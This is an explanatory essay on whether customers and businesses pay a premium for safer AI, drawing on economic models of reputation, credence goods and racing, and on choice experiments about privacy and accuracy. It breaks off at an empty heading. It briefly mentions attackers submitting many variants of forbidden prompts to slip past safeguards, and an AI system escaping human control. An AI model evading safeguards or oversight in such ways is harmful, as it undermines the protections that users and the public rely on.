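# Do customers and companies pay more for safer AI?

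## What counts as safer AI, and what a premium would look like

A safety premium is the extra money, market share or loyalty a seller gets because buyers think its product is safer than a rival's, all else being equal. AI sellers include developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; and Anthropic, which makes Claude and has long presented itself as the safety-minded one. The buyers range from students with a monthly subscription to the largest banks.

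If these buyers pay a premium for safer AI, a developer that neglects safety loses business, and competition pushes the whole industry to take more care. Otherwise, safety depends on law, liability (the duty to pay for harm one has caused) or developers' willingness to earn less.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic set out to build carefully, succeed commercially and so get AI companies to compete on safety, in a "race to the top". He has a stake in this idea, since his company expects to do well in such a race. But he no longer relies on it alone. In the same essay he warns that commercial incentives can also produce a race to the bottom, and he asks for coordination between companies and between governments. By November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he was proposing principles for legislation. The media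 scholar Dave Karpf, one of his critics, had argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that regulation shapes what a market rewards, and that an unregulated race for market share is likely to produce the worst outcomes.

Customers do exert some pressure. In the ordinary case described in the LessWrong essay *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a model turns out to be unreliable, customers complain, and the company hurries out a fix. But the essay adds that pressure to be safer doesn't guarantee that nobody acts unsafely. The size of the premium matters too. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, use a formal model to show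 how the advantage of moving first can lead firms to deploy AI too early. If a reputation for safety added 3% to a developer's revenue and releasing three months sooner added 10%, the premium would be real but would change very little.

### Private and public safety

"Safer" can mean at least five things to somebody choosing an AI product, and they differ in who gets the protection.

| What "safer" means | An everyday example | Who gains most |
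|---|---|---|
| Reliable answers | A travel agency's chatbot gives the correct terms for cancelling a booking | The buyer (private) |
| Data security and privacy | No outsider reads the contract that a lawyer pastes into an assistant | The buyer (private) |
| Protection of the user | A homework assistant directs a distressed teenager to a parent or a helpline | The user and the family (private) |
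| Limits on harmful use | An image generator refuses to make a fake nude picture of somebody's colleague | The colleague (public) |
| Lower risk of catastrophe | A developer holds back a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon | Everyone (public) |

Private safety protects the buyer, while public safety mostly protects other people, and economists expect markets to handle the two very differently. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains that market forces give companies a reason to make products safe for their customers, though a weaker one when customers cannot find out how safe a product is. Harm to people who are not customers is an externality, meaning that the company does not bear its cost, so companies tend to spend too little on preventing it.

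AI safety specialists usually divide the subject differently. Bengio and colleagues sort risks by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Their malfunctions include both a chatbot that gives false information and a system that slips out of human control. A buyer has good reason to pay to avoid the first. The second would be far worse, but one customer's purchase hardly changes its likelihood, and the customer gets the same protection if somebody else pays for it. So a survey showing that buyers would pay for "safe AI", where "safe" means fewer errors, is almost no evidence that they would pay to prevent a catastrophe.

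Whether safety is private or public also depends on the buyer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking. The customer never bought an AI model, so from the developer's perspective this is harm to an outsider. But the agency did buy one, and the mistake hurts its reputation, so it has a reason to pay the developer for a safer model or to spend money on further safety training itself. Business customers that worry about their reputation, regulators or lawsuits can therefore turn much public safety into private safety. This has limits, and Tsoy's model covers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risk.

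Protecting children raises a similar difficulty, because the person who pays may not be the person at risk. A parent buying a family subscription may look for child protections, while a sixteen-year-old with a free account may look for a product without them.

Private and public safety can also conflict. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, including those of business customers who previously had "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the provider does not keep their data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, as when somebody submits hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get through. The change mostly benefits public safety, but it reduced private safety for these customers. Those in regulated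 industries, where strict rules govern who may see a legal file or a patient's data, objected.

Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement in September. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the reversal to pushback from enterprises and notes that OpenAI had announced its own system for monitoring without retention a month earlier. Under Anthropic's replacement, customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, automated software scans them for signs of misuse, and the warnings go to the customer's staff. This presumably works better when the attacker has stolen a customer's passwords than when the attacker is the customer. For three months, then, Anthropic considered more monitoring safer, while a bank's compliance department considered less monitoring safer. A question such as "would you pay more for safer AI?"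 doesn't distinguish between these two meanings.

### The forms a premium can take

A higher price is the most obvious form of premium, but it may be the least common. Anthropic charges nothing for its new safeguards, according to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, though customers who store the logs themselves pay their cloud provider for the storage. More than 100 business customers helped design the safeguards, which suggests that they value them, but Anthropic's price list doesn't reflect this.

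Safer AI can also help a developer win more customers at the same price, or lose fewer when a rival releases a better model or something goes wrong. These gains are harder to see than a higher price, partly because of multihoming, which means using several competing AI services at once. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 and found that about 43% deliberately send different tasks to different services. (Zou works for Profound, a marketing-analytics company.) A user who loses confidence in one assistant can move sensitive work to another without cancelling anything.

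Meeting the requirements of regulated buyers mainly gives a provider access to more customers, rather than a higher price from each. A bank or a hospital may be unable to use a model at all until the provider meets its rules on data. One business customer in Anthropic's announcement says it can now apply AI to regulated and highly sensitive parts of its work where it could not before. Anthropic chose the testimonials, so they show little about how common the experience is, but the mechanism is plausible. It also supports Karpf's point about regulation, since much of what these buyers demand reflects legal requirements they already face.

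Cheaper insurance is the least direct form of price premium for safer AI. If insurers charge less to cover a company that uses a safer AI system, the company saves money and can afford to pay more for the system. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes this as part of a virtuous circle in which firms adopt better practices to get lower premiums, the practices become standard, and more firms then feel able to use the technology. But the paper also describes insurers retreating from AI, and an insurer that will not cover AI at all cannot offer a discount. AIUC, a start-up profiled by Fortune (2025), hopes to fill the gap by tying insurance for AI agents to its own safety standard. Its co-founder Rune Kvist forecasts a $500 billion market, though his company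 has a financial interest in that market.

Insurance may also be unable to cover the largest losses. Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market prospectus that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to pay, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. An insurer has little reason to price a loss it cannot cover, so insurance discounts will mostly reward protection against ordinary accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) offers one way around this problem. If a government made insurance compulsory and AI firms jointly owned the insurer, their contributions could fund safety research that benefits all of them. The law would require these contributions, though, so they would not be a premium that buyers choose to pay.

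A premium can also be negative. The summer's retention rule, a safety measure, made Anthropic's best models harder for some customers to use.

### Safety and capability come in the same box

A developer's safety reputation is what buyers believe about its safety, which may differ from the facts. A developer with a strong safety reputation may sell a lot because it also has the best model, so high sales alone don't show that the reputation attracts buyers.

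Anthropic has sold safety and model quality together for years. CIO Dive reported that in June 2024 Amodei told an audience at an Amazon Web Services event that the company could make its models "safe, secure, reliable, lower hallucinations", and that he saw no conflict between this and having the best model. When customers get both, it is hard for a researcher to tell which one they paid for.

Consumers present the same difficulty. When Zou asked people to rank the companies they trusted, Claude ranked above ChatGPT by 59 to 41 among those who ranked both, and above Gemini by 66 to 34. Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of users but was used for 33% of coding tasks. Its main users were also younger and more often male than those of ChatGPT and Gemini. They may have chosen Claude because they trusted it, or chosen it because it writes good code and come to trust it afterwards. Zou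 favors the second explanation, because 76% of Claude's users placed it among their three most trusted services, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but did not use it. But people who trusted Claude from the start would also have been more likely to start using it, and a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first.

Company results are also hard to interpret, because a revenue figure combines the effects of safety measures with those of other changes. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), considered disappointing after its earlier growth. He attributes the slowdown to Anthropic's models slipping relative to the competition, OpenAI's impressive new Astra model, and the retention rule, a safety measure that annoyed customers. He adds that some people blame the summer season.

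### What a clean test would need

A clean test would offer buyers two equally capable products that differ in safety, tell them about the difference, and have them spend real money. Buyers need to be told because they often cannot judge how safe an AI system is, even after using it (economists call such a product a credence good), and they will not pay more for a difference they do not know about.

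The market has come close to such a comparison by accident. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly against misuse in cyberattacks and biology. Comparing their sales would mostly measure who had access to which, because Anthropic uses the safeguards to justify offering Fable more widely. The retention rule is a more promising test. Over the summer, customers with zero data retention had to choose between keeping it and using the strongest models, so those who kept it gave up capability for privacy. The later safeguards change how data is protected but not the model's behaviour or price. Anthropic has the records that would show how many customers made each choice, but in its announcement it said only that "many" had found retention difficult.

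Researchers can also run their own experiments. In *PRISM-X* (2026), which tested models tailored to individual users, participants talked with four AI assistants and stated their willingness to pay for each, meaning the most they would pay for a week's subscription. The experimenters then picked one assistant at random. Anyone who had bid at least the cost of providing it got the subscription at that cost, and anyone who had bid less got nothing.

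The procedure gives people a reason to bid what a week is worth to them, because the bid decides whether they buy but does not affect the price. Suppose a week is worth £5 to someone. If the price is £3 and she bids £2 in the hope of a bargain, she misses a deal that would have left her £2 better off. If the price is £6 and she bids £7, she pays £6 for something worth £5 to her. She therefore does best by bidding £5. *PRISM-X* was not designed to measure safety, but the same procedure would show how much people would pay for safety if that were the only difference between the assistants.

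Most research falls short of this, and how far short depends on whether it records stated or revealed preference. Stated preference is what people say they would choose or pay when nothing is at stake. The simplest way to measure it is to ask them, but a better way is a choice experiment, in which people pick between products whose features and prices vary at random, so that a researcher can work out what each feature is worth to them. If human review of conversations puts people off a subscription as much as an extra $10 a month does, avoiding it is worth $10 a month to them. Zou ran such an experiment on privacy and estimated that keeping human reviewers out was worth $11.20 a month. The method isolates the value of one feature, which sales figures never do, but participants don't have to pay for what they choose.

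Revealed preference, an idea that the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, is what people's actual purchases show about what they value. Buyers spend real money, but the products they choose between also differ in ways other than safety. Some studies fall between surveys and actual purchases. In the experiment behind *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people bid for a label that guaranteed their data would not leak, and on average they bid close to what the protection was worth in theory. But the label removed all doubt, which no real AI provider can do, and the cost of a leak was easy to calculate, which is seldom true of real leaks.

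For AI, choice experiments and surveys of corporate buyers isolate safety but involve no payment. Prices, market shares and users' behaviour after a scandal do involve payment, but they also reflect factors other than safety. Markets for cars, privacy-branded products and fair-trade goods are older, so they provide a longer record of the size of the attitude-behaviour gap, the difference between what people say they care about and what they buy.

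## Why a market might or might not pay for safety

Buyers who cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one have no reason to pay more for either. The economist George Akerlof analysed the consequences in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). His example was second-hand cars, where owners know which cars are bad (the "lemons") and buyers don't.

Suppose the quality of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should sell. But at a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and the average car on offer is worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars sell. They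 would sell if buyers and sellers had the same information, even if neither had much.

AI does sell, so the extreme case, in which nothing sells, doesn't apply. But Akerlof also points out that when buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group. If buyers think chatbots sometimes make facts up, a developer that spends heavily on accuracy improves the reputation of chatbots in general, and its rivals benefit without paying.

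Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small market of this kind in *When Life Gives You AI*. Their 330 participants judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, and earned a little money for each correct answer. For each task, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, or lemons, 15%. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Some participants saw accuracy scores, but a third of the lemons had high scores too. When six of the ten systems were lemons, choosing one with a high score raised the chance of getting a good system from 40% to 67%, enough to make delegation worthwhile. When nine were lemons, the chance was still only 25%, and people did better on their own.

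The scores helped participants avoid lemons and earn more, except when most of the systems were lemons. But even people who could identify the good systems with certainty handed over only about 58% of the tasks. Because the researchers fixed the price, the experiment shows how information changes people's choices, but not how much they would pay.

In theory, good sellers could solve the problem by publishing the facts. If buyers can check what sellers publish, the best seller will publish, buyers will suspect those who don't, the second-best will then publish too, and so on. Erlei and colleagues point out that real sellers publish selectively, and AI developers can promote a good benchmark score while saying little about a model's limitations. Compulsory disclosure and independent checks have worked better. Hygiene report cards, for example, led more diners to choose restaurants with higher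 grades.

### Failures that buyers never see

The buyer of a credence good may never learn its quality, whereas the owner of a second-hand car usually does. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons, 1997) gives the example of a garage that replaces brake shoes too early: the new ones work, but the old ones would have too. A bad outcome can be just as uninformative. A wisdom tooth that was healthy at the last check-up may still start to hurt, so the pain doesn't prove that the dentist missed anything.

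Much of AI safety is hard for buyers to judge, even after they have used a product. A company whose data has never leaked can't tell whether its provider is careful or lucky. If a fraudster gets a chatbot to write convincing emails, that doesn't prove the developer was careless, because no safeguard stops everything. How much buyers can learn also depends on how closely they check. A lawyer who checks every citation soon knows how often an assistant invents one, while a lawyer who never checks may not find out until a judge notices.

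Even the bill can be a credence good, because many providers charge by the token (a word or part of one) and customers cannot easily verify the count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) examines providers' incentive to overstate it. The paper raises particular concern about the growing number of small providers, which have less reputation to lose.

### What it costs to keep a seller honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would make a seller keep its promises if no court enforced them and it placed no value on honesty. They concluded that the seller must earn enough from each sale to have something to lose. A seller whose price just covers its costs gains by cheating, even if every customer finds out the next day. They compare the extra that customers pay to "protection money". Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High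 Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also found that high-quality products must sell above cost when buyers cannot check quality in advance.

A short calculation gives the size of this premium. Let c_H be the cost of serving one user safely for a period, c_L the cost of doing it unsafely, p the price and r the interest rate per period. If the seller serves users unsafely, buyers find out with probability d in each period, and then they all leave for good.

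Cutting corners for one period saves c_H − c_L. Staying honest earns p − c_H in every later period, and that stream of income is worth (p − c_H)/r today. Cutting corners puts it at risk with probability d. Honesty therefore pays if

d × (p − c_H)/r ≥ c_H − c_L

which rearranges to

p ≥ c_H + (r/d)(c_H − c_L).

The last term is the premium. The condition is the same for a seller that plans to cheat until somebody notices.

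Suppose a safe service costs 12 a year per user to provide, an unsafe one costs 10, and the interest rate is 10%. If buyers always find out within the year that a service is unsafe, the price must be at least 12.20, a premium of 0.20 over the cost of the safe service. If they have only a 5% chance of finding out each year, the price must be at least 16.00, a premium of 4.00. At that interest rate, an income of 4 a year is worth 40, so a 5% chance of losing it is an expected loss of 2, which equals what the seller saves by providing the unsafe service.

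Shapiro made the same adjustment for hidden quality in an earlier version of his paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980). He used a safety feature as his example of something hard to detect even after purchase.

Sellers need the largest premium to prevent the failures that buyers rarely catch, and buyers have the least reason to believe promises about those failures. If customers have a 5% chance each year of catching a careless seller, there is about a 60% chance that they will have noticed nothing after ten years, in which case their experience will have been the same as that of customers who paid for care.

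A customer who understands the calculation won't be convinced by a premium that is too small. At a price of 14, she will conclude that the seller would profit from cutting corners, so she will expect the unsafe service and pay no more than 10. Suppose the safe service is worth 5 more to her than the unsafe one and costs only 2 more to provide. She and the seller could both gain from it, but she would have to pay 6 more to make the promise of safety believable, so she buys the unsafe one.

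A careful newcomer has an even harder time, because it must charge the unsafe price until buyers learn that it is careful. If they learn within a year, it loses 2 per user and then earns that back at 0.20 a year. If buyers have only a 5% chance of learning each year, it loses 2 per user every year for an average of twenty years. Shapiro therefore sees the premium as repayment for what the seller spent on building its reputation, rather than as a windfall.

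Monthly subscriptions change these numbers for faults that show up in ordinary use, because they give customers more chances to punish a bad seller. If buyers always catch corner-cutting within a month, the premium falls from 0.20 a year to less than 0.02. But frequent payment doesn't help with rare failures, because a 5% chance of discovery in a year is only about 0.4% in a month.

High development costs may help more. Klein and Leffler measure a seller's margin against the costs it could avoid by leaving the business. Leaving would not recover what a developer has already spent on training a model, so the developer has to charge more than the model costs to run. It loses that margin if its customers leave, so it has a reason to be careful even if none of them meant to pay for safety.

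Regulation can also reduce the premium. If a minimum standard raises the cost of the cheapest legal product from 10 to 11.50, corner-cutting saves only 0.50, and the premium in the 5% case falls from 4.00 to 1.00. Shapiro notes that such a standard hurts people who wanted the cheap version and benefits those who wanted the good one. Audits can reduce the premium too, by raising the chance of detection. That chance is probably low for promises about catastrophic risk. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that outsiders had done little to assess whether developers kept to their own safety frameworks, and that no standardised external audits existed.

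### Safety that benefits somebody else

Now suppose that everybody can see exactly how safe each product is. A safeguard costs 3 per user. It is worth 1 to the user and 4 to other people, perhaps because it stops the AI system from helping scammers. The total benefit is 5, so the safeguard is worth having. But a user who thinks only of herself will pay at most 1 for it, so a developer that adds it and raises the price by 3 will lose her to a rival, even though she knows how safe both products are.

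Altruism would lead her to pay the full 3 only if she valued a benefit to strangers at least half as much as the same benefit to herself.

Liability can also lead to safeguards without altruism, but whether it creates a safety premium depends on who is liable. If courts make the developer pay for the harm, the safeguard saves it 4 in damages for a cost of 3, so it installs the safeguard without any premium, whether or not its customers care. If courts instead hold a business customer responsible for what its chatbot does, the safeguard is worth 5 to that customer, which will look for a developer that offers it and pay extra.

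But no company can pay more than it has. If a developer worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion but the expected cost to its owners is only $10 million. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* likewise argues that companies may give too little weight to catastrophic failures because their losses are capped.

Tsoy models the case in which business customers bear the cost of accidents. Competition generally makes these customers invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because investing gives each an advantage over the others. The developer may still invest too little. Suppose an improvement costs the developer 6 and saves ten customers 1 each. The developer has to spend the 6 before it negotiates its fees. If each customer then keeps half of its saving, the developer gets back only 5 of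 the 10 saved and loses 1. Together, the customers would be willing to pay more, but each negotiates separately.

Fines for accidents and minimum standards both raise safety in this model, though a very strict standard could drive the developer out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a model with one developer and one company that adapts the developer's model for a particular use. There, a weak standard that applies only to the adapting company can make the final product less safe, because the developer then does less. Tsoy, who models several competing customers and makes different assumptions about the returns on safety spending, doesn't find this effect.

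### Racing to the top or to the bottom

Competition can strengthen or weaken all of these incentives. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argue that market forces, liability and regulation reward responsible development in most industries but are weaker in AI. They attribute this to uninformed customers, harm to outsiders, and developers who may be overconfident about their own systems. Regulators may also lack the technical knowledge they need, and companies can move to another country. If progress came in a sudden leap, the winner's lead might be so large that lost customers and lawsuits would come too late to matter.

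In their account of a race to the bottom, which draws on work by Armstrong and colleagues from 2016, one developer cuts back on testing to release sooner. This lowers the others' chances of winning, so they cut back too. Everybody ends up in roughly the same position as before, but with riskier products. Drug companies also gain from being first, so the three authors ask why they don't race to the bottom too. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure together make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. The drug industry's record therefore doesn't show that customers alone would be enough to prevent such a race.

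The fear of a race to the bottom depends on the first company gaining a substantial advantage. The three authors concede that it may not, since the second company can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios.

A developer's incentive to protect its reputation also depends on whether the race has an end. Klein and Leffler show that if buyers and sellers both know when a firm's last sale will be, no price premium can keep the firm honest. It will cheat on the last sale, and buyers, expecting this, will pay only for the worst quality. The firm then has no reason to be honest on the second-to-last sale either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. A developer that expects to build a decisive system in three years, and not to need customers after that, has little reason to protect its reputation.

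A short horizon raises the premium a developer needs to keep its product safe, even without a finish line. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-five chance that a rival's better model takes all of a developer's customers, however safe the developer's own model is. The developer's reputation is then worth less, so the premium in the earlier example rises from 0.20 to 0.75 if buyers always catch corner-cutting. If they catch it 5% of the time, the premium rises from 4 to 15, on a product that costs 12 to provide.

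*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind in a simplified game were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that players responded to their opponent's last move. Unlike the players, companies have lawyers and long-term contracts, but the result fits the idea that developers would cut safety because of competition and not only because they misjudge the risk.

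Developers could also hold back without encouragement from customers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. Nobody in the model pays extra for safety, but whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Both firms race if this risk is low and hold back to protect their own profits if it is high. In between, either can happen, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Restraint is also harder to sustain when a firm can build up a lead in secret.

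*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the reasons firms race into impatience, the risk they impose on others, and competition with rivals. A premium for safer AI would mainly affect competition, by making speed a less reliable way to win customers. It would do little about the risk to others.

The hope for a race to the top, which Amodei described as part of Anthropic's original plan, is that one developer adds a safeguard, customers prefer it, and rivals copy it to avoid losing business. For this to work, customers must notice the safeguard and want it for their own sake, and the business it attracts must be worth more to the developer than an earlier release.

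A company that leads on safety also loses its reward once rivals catch up. If they copy its safeguard within a month, the public gains a great deal, but the leader gets only a month of extra sales. Faster copying is better for everyone else but gives companies less reason to develop a safeguard first.

Competition might push the same companies to improve accuracy and data security, which customers want for themselves, while cutting back on testing for catastrophic risks, which no customer will pay for.

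### What the evidence should look like if the theory is right

In theory, buyers should pay more for safety that protects them than for safety that mainly protects other people. The best test is to ask the same people to value both, for example a guarantee that nobody reads their conversations and a safeguard that stops the AI from helping criminals. If respondents value the two about equally, either they are more altruistic than the theory assumes or they see the safeguard against criminals as protection for themselves.

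Buyers should also respond more to verified safety than to safety that a seller only claims. Erlei and colleagues cite experiments in which certification by a credible third party earned sizeable premiums. But market prices can be misleading, because good verification could make safe products cheaper. In the worked example, an audit that raised the chance of detection from 5% to certainty would let an honest seller charge 12.20 instead of 16. It makes more sense to measure which products people choose and how much they are willing to pay, as researchers have done with crash-test ratings for cars.

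Demand for safer AI should be strongest among buyers who are liable for its mistakes. A hospital that is liable for its chatbot's advice should care more about safety than a student with a free account. But hospitals differ from students in many other ways, so comparing the two wouldn't show that liability causes the difference. It would be more convincing if hospitals began asking for safeguards just after a court made one of them pay for a chatbot's mistake.

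## Choice experiments and willingness-to-pay surveys of AI users

A choice experiment measures willingness to pay without asking people to name a price. The experiments on AI have mostly measured what people would pay for accuracy and privacy, both forms of private safety.

### How choices become money

Researchers usually analyse the choices with a conditional logit, a model that gives every product a score. Each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, called its coefficient, and so does each unit of price. Personal tastes that the researchers can't observe add a random amount on top, and people choose the product with the highest total. If V is the part of the score that comes from features and price, the probability that somebody chooses product j is

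exp(V_j) / Σ exp(V_k)

where the sum covers all the products on offer. The researchers then look for the coefficients that best fit the choices people made.

Wang, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health*, applied this model to 957 women at a hospital in Hebei, China. Each woman chose several times between two hypothetical health chatbots, or neither. The coefficient was 0.940 for 100% accuracy rather than 60%, and −0.095 for each yuan added to the monthly price.

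If two chatbots cost the same and differ only in that accuracy, the accurate one scores 0.940 higher, and the formula predicts that 72% of the women who pick one of the two will pick it. Each yuan added to its monthly price lowers its score by 0.095. When it costs about 9.9 yuan more (0.940/0.095), the scores are equal and the women split evenly. Willingness to pay for the accuracy is therefore about 9.9 yuan a month, or $1.40.

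The 9.9 yuan figure is an average. All 957 women might care a little about accuracy, or a minority might care a great deal while the majority don't, and a seller would set very different prices in those two cases. A seller also couldn't simply add 9.9 yuan to its price, because a rival with an equally accurate chatbot could undercut it.

### Accuracy and data collection in a Chinese hospital

Wang and colleagues found that women would pay 5.9 yuan a month more for a chatbot that was right 70% of the time than for one that was right 60% of the time. They would pay 5.4 yuan more for 80% accuracy, 6.7 for 90% and 9.9 for 100%. The women seem to have cared about avoiding the worst chatbot and getting a perfect one, but hardly at all about the steps between. The estimates are rough (the 5.9 yuan could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6 to 9.2), so this pattern may be noise. If it is real, it is a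 problem for developers, who can offer improvements from 70% to 90% but not perfect accuracy.

Respondents were willing to pay an estimated 0.8 yuan more a month for a chatbot that did not collect background information, but the underlying coefficient (0.080) could not be distinguished from zero. The researchers still recommend privacy protection.

There are reasons not to rely on this result. The fieldwork ran from December 2022 to February 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, so many of the women were probably judging a kind of product they had never used. Gynaecologists recruited them from their own patients, who had presumably just told a hospital far more than a chatbot would ask. The phrase "collecting background information" also doesn't specify who would see the information, which turns out to matter a lot.

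### Who reads the conversation

In Zou's experiment, 1,999 American users each made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. Each choice concerned a task the respondent already used AI for. The plans varied in their monthly price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the provider trained its models on them, and whether the answers contained sponsored content.

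| What the plan offered | Value per month | Value for non-sensitive tasks | Value for highly sensitive tasks | Share of choices with this as the main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | about the same | about the same | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 | 16% |
| A lower price | – | – | – | 38% |

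Respondents would pay nearly four times as much to keep people from reading their conversations as to keep the conversations from being used for training. Zou thinks they picture an employer, a contractor or a government official reading their words, and mind that more than their words being used to train a model. Respondents valued protection from reviewers and from training more as the task became more sensitive, while their dislike of advertising stayed about the same, as one would expect if they were thinking about the choices rather than clicking through them.

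The $11.20 is a premium for private safety that may partly come at the expense of public safety. If a provider uses human reviewers to spot customers planning attacks or fraud, a customer who pays to remove the reviewers also removes a safeguard that protects strangers. Anthropic's business customers made a similar complaint about its retention rule. None of Zou's features concerned dangerous behaviour by the model itself.

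The dollar amounts also warrant some caution. Respondents paid nothing, and Zou describes the amounts as relative valuations rather than market prices. They are reported without margins of error. They also exclude choices in which a respondent rejected both plans, so they describe trade-offs among people who had already decided to take a plan, not the whole market.

Outside the experiment, only 18% of respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection, though more than 80% said they were concerned about how providers use their conversations. This gap between attitudes and behaviour is often called the "privacy paradox". Zou attributes it to ignorance, since roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Respondents who did know used 0.34 more protective tools, out of a possible five, than those who did not. These tools included temporary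 chats and deleting the history. One extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with using only 0.17 more tools.

That comparison overstates the importance of knowledge relative to concern, though. Knowing the policy is a yes-or-no measure, while concern is measured on a scale of several points, and a two-point difference in concern is associated with as many extra tools as knowing the policy. People who care about privacy are also more likely to look up the policy. Zou may still be right that a clearer statement of what happens to conversations would change behaviour, but one survey isn't enough to show that.

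Zou, who works in marketing analytics, advises providers who compete on privacy to advertise limits on human access rather than limits on training. Most customers would probably not pay $11.20 for a promise to limit human access, judging by the share who have ever paid for privacy.

### Bids with real money

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* removed one of these weaknesses by paying participants according to their choices. Its 610 participants shopped on a simulated online platform and earned coins, with 50 coins worth a dollar. A standard basket of products earned them 20 coins. A basket personalised by an AI system earned them 35 but required them to share personal data. If the data leaked, a seller's pricing algorithm would later charge them 30 coins more.

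Half the participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, and the other half knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. Within each half, a comparison group faced the same odds of losing the same 30 coins, but through a random surcharge instead of a leak. Any difference between the leak and surcharge groups must therefore come from feelings about privacy.

When the odds were known, about half of each group took the personalised basket, which was worth 26 coins on average (35 minus 30% of 30), 6 more than the safe one. When the odds were vague, 56% of the surcharge group took it, compared with 42% of the group at risk of having their preferences leaked and 34% of the group at risk of having their age, gender and income leaked.

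Real AI providers don't publish the probability of a leak, so their customers face a vague risk. On these figures, a provider that could give a credible number might gain quite a few users without charging any of them more.

After shopping, participants bid for a label that would guarantee no leak in a second round. The bidding worked like the procedure in *PRISM-X*, with a random price between 0 and 30 coins, so people did best by bidding what the label was worth to them.

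The label's value depends on what a person would do without it. It is worth 15 coins to someone who would otherwise avoid the AI system, because they go from 20 coins to 35. Someone who would use the AI system anyway, and faces a known 30% risk, saves 9 coins on average and avoids any distress a leak would cause. The label should not be worth more than 15 coins to anyone, because the standard basket is always available as a safe alternative.

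Bids averaged close to 15 coins, but the pattern was the reverse of the prediction. People who had avoided the AI system bid 13.6 coins, and people who had used it bid 17.7, which is more than the label could earn them. The researchers conclude that people will overpay for certainty, especially people who like personalised services.

People may pay for privacy, but the bids are weaker evidence of this than they seem. The scale ran from 0 to 30, so participants who did not know what to bid and chose the midpoint, 15, would have matched the theoretical optimum by accident. The surcharge group, which faced no risk of a leak, also bid about as much as the others. So the average bid may reflect a dislike of losing money, or uncertainty about the task, more than a wish for privacy.

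Participants showed clearer concern for privacy later, when those who learned that their data had leaked could revise their bids and raised them by about 3 to 4 coins. People in the surcharge group who learned that they would have to pay the surcharge hardly changed their bids. But the increase was a response to a leak that had just happened, and most buyers have not recently experienced a leak when they choose a provider.

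Real labels would be worth less because they leave some doubt. A label that cut the risk from 30% to 15% would save a user 4.5 coins on average instead of 9, and she would expect to save even less if she thought the certifier might be wrong. The researchers call their result an upper bound on what verified labels could achieve.

Evidence on ordinary labels is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment services, reviews earlier work in which trust seals increased people's trust in shopping websites, but also a 2024 experiment in which AI certification labels had no effect. It also suggests that labels may help a system that people find untrustworthy but add nothing to one they already trust. If that holds for AI assistants, a certificate would help an unknown start-up more than it would help Google. In surveys, about 71% of investors who had used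 a robo-advisor said that certification was very important when they looked for a financial adviser, but saying so did not commit them to paying for it.

### Paying for fewer mistakes

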